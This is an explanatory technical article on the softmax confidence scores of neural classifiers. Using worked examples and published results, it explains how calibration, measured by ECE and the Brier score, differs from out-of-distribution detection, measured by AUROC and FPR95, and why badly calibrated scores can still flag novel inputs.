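# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection: why softmax scores can detect novel inputs even when poorly calibrated

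## What are softmax scores, calibration and out-of-distribution detection?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives each answer a confidence score. If the network is calibrated, a user can read this score as the probability that the answer is right, so answers scored at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs unlike the network's training data. The simplest method is to flag inputs with low scores. This can work even when the network is poorly calibrated, because its scores can still be lower, on average, for unfamiliar inputs.

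### From logits to a score

Take an image classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses. For each photo the network computes one unnormalised number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With K classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability for class k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. That largest value is the softmax score, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the confidence.

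Suppose a photo produces the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network answers "cat" with a softmax score of 0.84. The probabilities of the trained classes always sum to one, with no share for "none of these", so even a photo of a truck is divided between cat, dog and horse. With K classes, the score can't fall below 1/K, which is one third here.

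### Calibration and how to measure it

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a probability of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained after 8 of those, or 53%, so the forecasts were a little low. No single forecast could have shown this, because calibration is a property of a long run of predictions.

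For classifiers, the usual definition is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for its score and $Y$ for the true class. The network is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This condition concerns only the top class. A stricter version requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the observed class frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that papers often don't clearly distinguish the two.

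Since scores vary continuously, nobody can check the condition at each exact value of p. Researchers instead sort test predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score, bin by bin. Points on the diagonal mean calibration, points below it mean overconfidence (the scores are higher than the accuracy), and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n predictions in M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, it is

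$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

where acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf its average score. Say the cat, dog and horse classifier labels 100 test photos. Sixty fall into a bin with average score 0.95, and 51 of those are right (0.85). Forty fall into a bin with average score 0.70, and 26 are right (0.65). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

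ECE is easy to compute, but its value depends on how the experimenter draws the bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) documents this sensitivity on networks fine-tuned for image classification. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while other studies use 15 or 100 bins holding equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere.

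A deeper limitation is that calibration barely constrains individual scores. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor can be calibrated while giving the same base rate for every input. If cats, dogs and horses are equally common, a classifier that gives every photo one third for each class will be right a third of the time and have an ECE of zero. But because its scores are the same for every photo, they can't be used to tell which ones it got wrong. These scores lack refinement, which is how well a score separates cases with different outcomes, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to them.

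### Overconfidence in 2017, and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues reported that the deep networks of their day were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85% on the same data, although it was less accurate. Most of the other combinations of network and dataset they tried had an ECE between 4 and 10%.

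They linked the problem to greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but did not claim that these factors cause it. Their explanation involves the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by pushing its probabilities for the true classes closer to one. The loss on test images then gets worse while accuracy improves. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss.

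Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommended, divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the softmax score drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answer is still "cat" and accuracy does not change.

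To choose T, the experimenter sets aside labelled in-distribution images that the network did not train on, freezes the network, and searches for the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood (the loss) on those images. If photos with the logits above turn out to be cats 60% of the time and dogs 40%, then at T = 1 the loss is 0.17 on each cat and 2.17 on each dog, an average of 0.97. At T = 2 it is 0.46 and 1.46, an average of 0.86. T = 2 is therefore the better choice, and its score of 0.63 is also much closer to the true 60%. Real validation sets mix many logit patterns, and the same T applies to all of them. The search is still short because T is a single number and the loss is convex in 1/T. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations.

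It worked very well on their data. The ECE of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 went from 16.53% to 1.26%, and temperature scaling did about as well as or better than methods with many more parameters on most of the image datasets. The fitting procedure assumes that the validation and test images come from the same distribution, and no novel input enters it. (A change of temperature can also alter the order in which scores rank different inputs, which matters for detection.)

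### Newer architectures

The 2017 result no longer holds for deep networks in general, though it is still widely cited as if it did. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Two designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, the larger models were more accurate but still slightly worse calibrated, as in 2017, and family mattered more than size for calibration.

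*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three high-accuracy designs with heavy pretraining, were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas earlier models had tended to be overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so most of the gap came from a uniform bias that one parameter could remove. The paper interprets the results as a new trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but it compares three new models with three older ones, so the shift to underconfidence seems better supported than a general trade-off. On four biomedical image sets the ranking changed, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

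Studies also differ on how pretraining data affects calibration. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect within one ResNet-based family, even when the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 ImageNet models, found that training on a larger dataset improved calibration for both convolutional networks and transformers. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that those that started from large pretrained "foundation" models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. On balance, this evidence suggests that pretraining helps, though the effect may well depend on what else changes along with the data.

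Overconfidence also persists. In *ADS-C* (2026), a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ten-class sibling of CIFAR-100, has a median softmax score above 0.99999. This score doesn't measure calibration error, but for the network to be calibrated, it could make no more than one mistake per 100,000 answers in the higher-scoring half. Changed conditions also make networks overconfident even when they look well calibrated on clean data. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, on satellite and aerial photographs. On two colour-image datasets, encoders pretrained on Earth imagery and those pretrained on everyday photographs had nearly the same ECE on clean images, 0.023 and 0.024 respectively. Under heavy simulated cloud, these rose to 0.44 and 0.25.

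### Inputs from outside the training distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. For example, a forest under haze in a satellite image is still a forest, and "forest" is still one of the classifier's classes. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes, so every answer the network can give is wrong. This happens when the cat, dog and horse classifier is shown a photo of a truck. Detection research usually concerns semantic shift. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as semantically different ones for which the model should not make a prediction.

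The abbreviation "OOD" causes some confusion. Hesse and colleagues use "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on sketches and stylised pictures of the trained classes, where a right answer exists. A network can do well on this measure and still call a truck a horse with a score of 0.99.

Novel inputs also differ in how novel they are. For the example classifier, a wolf or a donkey is near-OOD because it shares most of its visual features with a trained class, while a scanned handwritten digit is far-OOD. In benchmarks for networks trained on CIFAR-100, the photographs of CIFAR-10 commonly serve as a near-OOD set and the handwritten digits of MNIST as a far-OOD set. Averaging results over both kinds can hide a large difference. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that specialised OOD scores brought notable gains on far-OOD inputs but only marginal gains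 on near-OOD inputs.

### Detection by threshold

A detector needs a score and a threshold. It accepts an input as in-distribution if the score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. The softmax score is the oldest common choice in deep learning, but a detector can use any other number computed from the network instead.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose four ID photos of cats and dogs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two OOD photos of trucks score 0.85 and 0.50. The first truck scores below two of the animals and the second below all four, so the ID photo scores higher in six of the eight pairs and the AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. An uninformative score would get 0.5, and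 perfect separation gives 1.

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, so lower is better. With 20 animal photos, the threshold has to accept 19. If the lowest animal score is 0.41 and the next lowest is 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 3 of 10 truck photos score 0.62 or more, FPR95 is 30%. A few low-scoring ID photos can lower the threshold, so a score with a good AUROC can still have a poor FPR95.

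### Three tasks for one score

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, is the task of separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on ID inputs. AUROC measures this too, with right answers in place of ID inputs and wrong answers in place of OOD inputs. The other common measure, AURC, comes from selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of inputs answered. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate on the answered inputs at each level of coverage, and AURC is the area under that curve.

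Suppose a network classifies four animal photos, ranked from highest to lowest score, and gets only the third wrong. The error rate is 0 after one photo, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after all four, so AURC is roughly the average of these, 0.146. If the wrong answer had come last, AURC would have been 0.063. The difference, 0.083, is the excess AURC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses excess AURC as its main measure of failure prediction because plain AURC is also lower for more accurate networks, which makes networks of different accuracy hard to compare.

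| Task | What the score should predict | On which inputs | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The share of right answers among predictions with that score | ID inputs, sometimes also the same classes under changed conditions | Reliability diagram, ECE, Brier score |
| Misclassification detection | Whether this particular answer is right | ID inputs | AUROC of right against wrong answers, AURC, excess AURC |
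| OOD detection | Whether the input comes from the training distribution | A mixture of ID and novel inputs | AUROC of ID against OOD inputs, FPR95 |

Softmax scores cannot be calibrated on novel inputs. Every answer to a truck photo is wrong, so a calibrated score would be 0, but the top score of a three-class softmax is always at least one third. The two detection tasks can also require opposite scores for the same photo. If the network mistakes a blurred cat for a dog, the score should be low for misclassification detection, because the answer is wrong, but high for OOD detection, because the photo shows one of the trained classes.

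## How can a badly calibrated score still detect novel inputs?

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether an ordinary classifier's softmax score can detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on images, text and speech, then ran each network on test inputs from its own dataset and on inputs from elsewhere. They computed the AUROC of the scores and reported the mean score on the outside inputs.

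The image classifiers were a small three-layer network for the MNIST digits and a 40-layer residual network for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The outside images included photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset, printed letters from notMNIST, and random noise. For text, the outside inputs included news stories on subjects that Hendrycks and Gimpel had left out of training. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on the Wall Street Journal and ran it on tweets and blogs.

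| Trained on | Outside inputs | Mean score on outside inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST letters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 12 other subjects | 0.47 | 0.95 |
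| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The digit classifier gave pure noise a mean score of 0.91, although none of its answers could be right. Most digits must have scored even higher, because the AUROC was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

Detection depends on the scores of familiar inputs as well as those of outside inputs, so the mean score on outside inputs alone doesn't predict it well. Both CIFAR networks gave noise a mean score of 0.77, yet the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network probably did worse because it also gave lower scores to its own test images, 21% of which it got wrong, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 network. On SUN scenes, the CIFAR-100 network had the lower AUROC even though it also had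 the lower mean score.

The weblogs had the highest mean score in the table and the lowest AUROC, and Hendrycks and Gimpel marked them as unusually close to the training data. The weblogs and tweets are also cases of covariate shift, because their words are still nouns and verbs that the tagger can tag correctly. The images and the held-out news subjects are better evidence about novel inputs in the sense used here.

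Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. Part of their evidence was that the CIFAR-10 network's wrong answers had a mean score of 0.80, but a perfectly calibrated network can produce the same figure. For example, a network could score 75 of 100 photos at 1.0 and get them all right, and score the other 25 at 0.8 and get 20 of them right. It would be perfectly calibrated and make 5% errors, and its wrong answers would have a mean score of 0.80. A year later, Guo and colleagues provided the evidence that deep networks of the time were badly calibrated on their own test data.

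According to *VOLTA* (2026), the softmax score is still a reference point for new detectors. Other detectors often do better. Hendrycks and Gimpel beat it with an extra network component trained to recognise distorted inputs, which raised the average AUROC for an MNIST classifier from 0.93 to 1.00. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the softmax score has an average AUROC of 0.82 (ranging from 0.72 to 0.88) and an average FPR95 of 57% on five sets of outside images. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network, averages 0.87 and 42%. The softmax score's performance also depends heavily on the training data. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), its AUROC ranges from 0.98 for a network trained on colon images to 0.56 for one trained on rock images.

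### Why rescaling the score leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger. Write $s(x_1), \dots, s(x_n)$ for the scores of n ID inputs and $s(u_1), \dots, s(u_m)$ for those of m OOD inputs. As in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}(s) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) > s(u_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) = s(u_j)] \right)$$

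where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Now replace every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, meaning that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. Consider any pair of one ID and one OOD input:

- If the ID input had the higher score, it still does, and the pair still counts 1.
- If the scores were equal, they are still equal, and the pair still counts one half.
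- If the ID input had the lower score, it still does, and the pair still counts 0.

No term of the sum changes, so AUROC(g(s)) = AUROC(s). Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, state this result for AUROC in general and conclude that AUROC carries no information about calibration. FPR95 doesn't change either, because if the threshold t on s accepts 95% of the ID inputs, the threshold g(t) on g(s) accepts the same inputs, both ID and OOD.

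A strictly increasing map g can change the ECE, even though it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time. Multiplying all its scores by 0.01 makes every score at most 0.01, so the ECE is about 0.95. Replacing each score s with 0.99 + 0.01s instead makes every score greater than 0.99, so the ECE is about 0.05. If accuracy rises steadily with the score, g can also replace each score with the accuracy at that score, which makes the ECE zero. All three versions have the same AUROC. The Brier score also depends on more than the ranking, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a proof that a strictly increasing map can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

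This is why researchers often prefer AUROC when they don't trust a score's scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses AUROC rather than ECE to evaluate a language model's stated confidence, because that confidence can rank answers well even when its scale is wrong. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) make the same distinction between measures that depend on the size of the scores and measures that depend on their order, and observe that the two have largely separate literatures.

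The proof has two conditions that matter in practice. First, g must be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a function that never decreases but can be flat, so it can turn different scores into ties. In the earlier example, four animal photos scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 and two truck photos scored 0.85 and 0.50, for an AUROC of 0.75. Merging 0.80 with 0.85 changes that pair's count from 0 to one half and raises the AUROC to 0.81, while merging 0.85 with 0.90 changes that pair's count from 1 to one half and lowers the AUROC to 0.69.

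Extreme overconfidence can also create ties through rounding. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so two scores closer to 1 than that become identical and their order is lost.

Second, the new score must depend on the old score alone. Temperature scaling doesn't meet this condition, because it acts on the logits, and two inputs with the same score can have different logits.

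### Two extreme cases

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for detection. If every input gets the same score, equal to the network's accuracy, the ECE is zero, as in the earlier example where every photo scored one third. But every ID input then ties with every OOD input, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tried this on a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as the score for each of 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% that temperature scaling achieved. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predicted classes didn't change. The Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, and the average negative log-likelihood more than doubled. Judged only by accuracy and ECE, this method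 would look like the best of those they compared, and they found that many influential papers report little else. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that people can use the same trick to win competitions.

A constant score can even look better calibrated than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes how a forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets a measured calibration error no higher, and often lower, than one who reports the true probabilities. Always predicting the base rate puts all the outcomes in one group, while reporting the true probabilities spreads them over many smaller groups, where chance produces larger gaps between forecast and frequency.

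At the opposite extreme, a score can detect OOD inputs perfectly regardless of its calibration. Suppose every ID input scores 0.99 and every OOD input scores 0.98. Every ID input then scores higher than every OOD input, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 separates the two sets without error. This holds whether the network is right on 99% of the ID inputs, which gives an ECE of zero, or on only half of them, which gives an ECE of 0.49.

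A badly calibrated score can detect novel inputs well, but only if the user chooses the threshold by looking at the scores of in-distribution inputs. Someone who instead read the scores as probabilities and rejected everything below 0.5 would accept every novel input.

### An example with 100 familiar and 100 novel inputs

Real networks fall between these extremes. Consider one that gives only two scores, 0.99 and 0.90, on 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs:

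| Score | ID inputs | Right answers among them | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 |

The network is badly overconfident. Its scores on ID inputs average 0.97, but only 64 of the 100 answers are right. The ECE is

$$0.8 \times |0.70 - 0.99| + 0.2 \times |0.40 - 0.90| = 0.232 + 0.100 = 0.332$$

Its mean score on the OOD inputs is 0.92, about what Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave to noise, but the score still helps distinguish ID from OOD inputs. A random ID input scores 0.99 with probability 0.8, and a random OOD input scores 0.90 with probability 0.8, so the ID input scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs. They tie at 0.99 in 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the pairs and at 0.90 in 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

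We can replace each score with the accuracy of its group, so that 0.99 becomes 0.70 and 0.90 becomes 0.40. This removes all of the calibration error, reducing the ECE from 0.332 to zero. Detection gets no better or worse, because 0.70 is still larger than 0.40, so every pair is ranked as before and the AUROC is still 0.80.

A detector that rejects inputs with the lower score catches 80 of the 100 novel inputs and wrongly rejects 20 of the familiar ones. However, FPR95 is 100%, because to accept at least 95% of the familiar inputs, the threshold has to drop to the lower score, so the detector accepts every input. This is partly an artefact of having only two scores, but relabelling the scores can't fix it.

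### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement

The relabelling changes one part of the network's error and leaves another part alone. The Brier score makes it possible to measure both. Apply it to the event "the answer is right", so that each ID input contributes $(s - r)^2$, where s is its score and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group where every input has score s and a share a of the answers are right, the average contribution is

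$$a(1-s)^2 + (1-a)s^2 = (s-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between score and accuracy. The second term doesn't contain s, and it is largest when half the answers in the group are right and zero when they are all right or all wrong.

With $n_j$ of the n inputs in group j, the score as a whole is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(s_j - a_j)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\, a_j(1-a_j)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

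Lower is better for both parts. In the example, the calibration part is 0.8 × 0.29² + 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.117 and the refinement part is 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.216. They add up to a Brier score of 0.333. Relabelling the scores as 0.70 and 0.40 reduces the calibration part to zero without changing the refinement part.

The same kind of split exists for every proper scoring rule, including the negative log-likelihood. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) interprets the calibration part as the amount by which the best possible relabelling of the scores would reduce the loss, and the refinement part as the loss that remains afterwards. In its experiment training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest points at different times. A network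 can therefore pass its best calibration while its refinement is still improving, or the reverse. ECE isn't the calibration part of such a split, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) makes clear, and the two can differ a lot in size. Here ECE is 0.332 and the calibration part is 0.117.

Weather forecasts can be poorly calibrated and still carry useful information. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) compared four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266. Forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day would have scored better, at 0.244. But miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the ensemble's score, the most of any method. Without it, the score would have been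 0.200, better than two of the other three methods after the same correction. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample is small and Dimitriadis and colleagues computed the correction on the same 86 days.

Refinement is still not the same thing as order. It depends on which inputs share a score, and a relabelling that keeps the groups apart leaves it unchanged even if it reverses them. Several relabellings of the 100-input example illustrate this:

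| Score replacing 0.99 | Score replacing 0.90 | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | AUROC, ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (no change) | 0.90 (no change) | 0.332 | 0.117 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0.630 | 0.412 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.278 | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

The fourth row swaps the two scores. This lowers the ECE from 0.332 to 0.278 but reduces the AUROC to 0.20, so the novel inputs now usually score higher than the familiar ones. In the last row, every input scores 0.64, the network's overall accuracy. The ECE is perfect, as in the second row, but the refinement part is worse because the score no longer distinguishes the group the network gets 70% right from the group it gets 40% right.

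### Why good scores on familiar inputs don't guarantee detection

OOD detection differs from refinement, so a network with good refinement may still fail to detect novel inputs. The refinement part in the table concerns only right and wrong answers on ID inputs. OOD detection has to separate all ID inputs, including those the network gets wrong, from OOD inputs, which are not used to compute the Brier score or the ECE.

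If the 100 ID inputs keep their relabelled scores of 0.70 and 0.40 and all 100 novel inputs score 0.95, the novel inputs outscore every ID input and the AUROC is 0. If the novel inputs all score 0.35 instead, the AUROC is 1. The ECE is zero and the refinement part is 0.216 in both cases. ECE is an average over the ID distribution, so it doesn't constrain the scores of inputs that this distribution never produces. The AUROCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported are therefore an empirical finding about how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, and nobody could have derived them from the networks' calibration.

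A score can also detect novel inputs perfectly while containing no information about which in-distribution answers are right. This happens, for example, when all in-distribution inputs score 0.99 and all out-of-distribution inputs score 0.98.

Some papers treat calibration and OOD detection as separate requirements. Silva Filho and colleagues leave OOD inputs out of their survey of calibration. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses "calibration" for both but defines it differently for each. On ID data, confidence should match accuracy, and on OOD data, the network's output should be highly uncertain. A network can meet the first requirement and fail the second, so "well calibrated" may mean different things in different papers.

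One could instead require calibration on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, counting every answer to a novel input as wrong. This would constrain the scores of novel inputs, but the calibrated scores would depend on how common novel inputs are. With 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, the model answers 56 of the 100 inputs in the higher-scoring group correctly and 8 of the 100 in the lower-scoring group, so the calibrated scores would be 0.56 and 0.08. With only 10 OOD inputs, split between the groups in the same proportions, they would be 0.68 and 0.29. The AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, because it is computed from pairs of one ID and one OOD input and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

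## Why do novel inputs usually get lower softmax scores?

Novel inputs usually get lower softmax scores because of two side effects of ordinary training, according to Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. The last layer spreads the classes evenly, and the earlier layers respond mainly to features that distinguish those classes. They noted that the softmax score detects novel inputs with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The AUROC would be about 0.5, no better than guessing, if nothing in an ordinary classifier made it less confident far from its training data, as critics of the score often argue.

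### Feature length and angle

All layers before the last turn an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. Leaving aside a small constant called the bias, the logit for class k is the dot product of the two vectors, which depends on their lengths and the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k$$

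The length of h reflects how strongly the network responds to the input. The cosine reflects how well the pattern of features matches class k. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose class 1 has the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $\exp(z_1)$ gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \exp(-\|h\|\, d_k)}, \qquad d_k = \|w_1\|\cos\theta_1 - \|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$$

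Every $d_k$ is at least zero because class 1 has the largest logit. If h gets shorter without changing direction, each exponential grows and the score falls, reaching 1/K at length zero. Halving the length halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. So if a network produces a shorter h for novel inputs, their scores fall as they would at a higher temperature.

A feature vector that turns away from the predicted class may turn towards another class or away from all of them, and Pearce and colleagues showed that for some arrangements of the weight vectors, reducing the largest cosine doesn't lower the score. It does lower the score when the weight vectors have equal lengths and evenly spread directions. The weight vectors then sum to zero, so the cosines also sum to zero, and if the largest falls, the others must rise in total. Pearce and colleagues proved that the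 score falls in this arrangement for two classes, for three, and for so many classes that the weight vectors are almost perpendicular.

### A simplified formula and two photos

Pearce and colleagues combined the two quantities in one formula. It assumes evenly spread weight vectors of length one and no biases. It also assumes that h has a cosine of −1/(K−1) with every class except the predicted one. The top logit is then $\|h\|\cos\theta_1$, every other logit is $-\|h\|/(K-1)$, and

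$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\|h\|\left(\cos\theta_1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)}$$

Take the cat, dog and horse classifier, so K = 3. Say a photo of a dog produces a feature vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.95 to the dog weights. A photo of a truck produces a shorter vector, of length 3, and its closest match is a cosine of 0.60. The two middle rows of the table change one quantity at a time:

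| Input | Length of h | Largest cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 5 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Same length, less familiar pattern | 5 | 0.60 | 0.992 |
| Same pattern, shorter vector | 3 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Truck photo | 3 | 0.60 | 0.931 |

The truck's score of 0.93 is absurd as a probability, but a threshold of 0.95 would still separate the two photos.

The formula is a rough guide, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that they traded accuracy for interpretability. It sets every cosine except the largest to −1/(K−1). When the weight vectors are evenly spread, the cosines must sum to zero, so those values are possible only if the largest cosine is 1. The truck's other two cosines sum to −0.6, but the formula uses values that sum to −1. The truck's exact score is between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on how unequal those two cosines are. The dog's exact score is still above 0.99, so the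 true gap between the two photos' scores is wider than the formula gives.

### How training spreads the classes evenly

If the class vectors are evenly spread, the number of classes determines the angle between any two of them. If K unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, the dot product of the sum with itself gives K + K(K−1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K−1). With two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with a thousand they are almost perpendicular.

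Training tends to produce this arrangement because the loss is lowest when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. Pearce and colleagues proved that the arrangement minimises the usual loss combined with a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes equally common classes, bell-shaped clusters, class averages of fixed length and at least K−1 features. They then measured the last layers of real networks, from a small LeNet trained on two digits to an EfficientNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The biases were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and most cosines between them were close to −1/(K−1). The fit was looser with many classes because related classes, such as dog breeds, shared features and had weight vectors pointing in somewhat similar directions.

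The arrangement of the classes matters because the softmax score is low near the boundaries between classes and high deep inside a class's region. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects a novel input only if it lands closer to a boundary than about 95% of the familiar ones. Spreading the classes evenly leaves more room for novel inputs to land that close.

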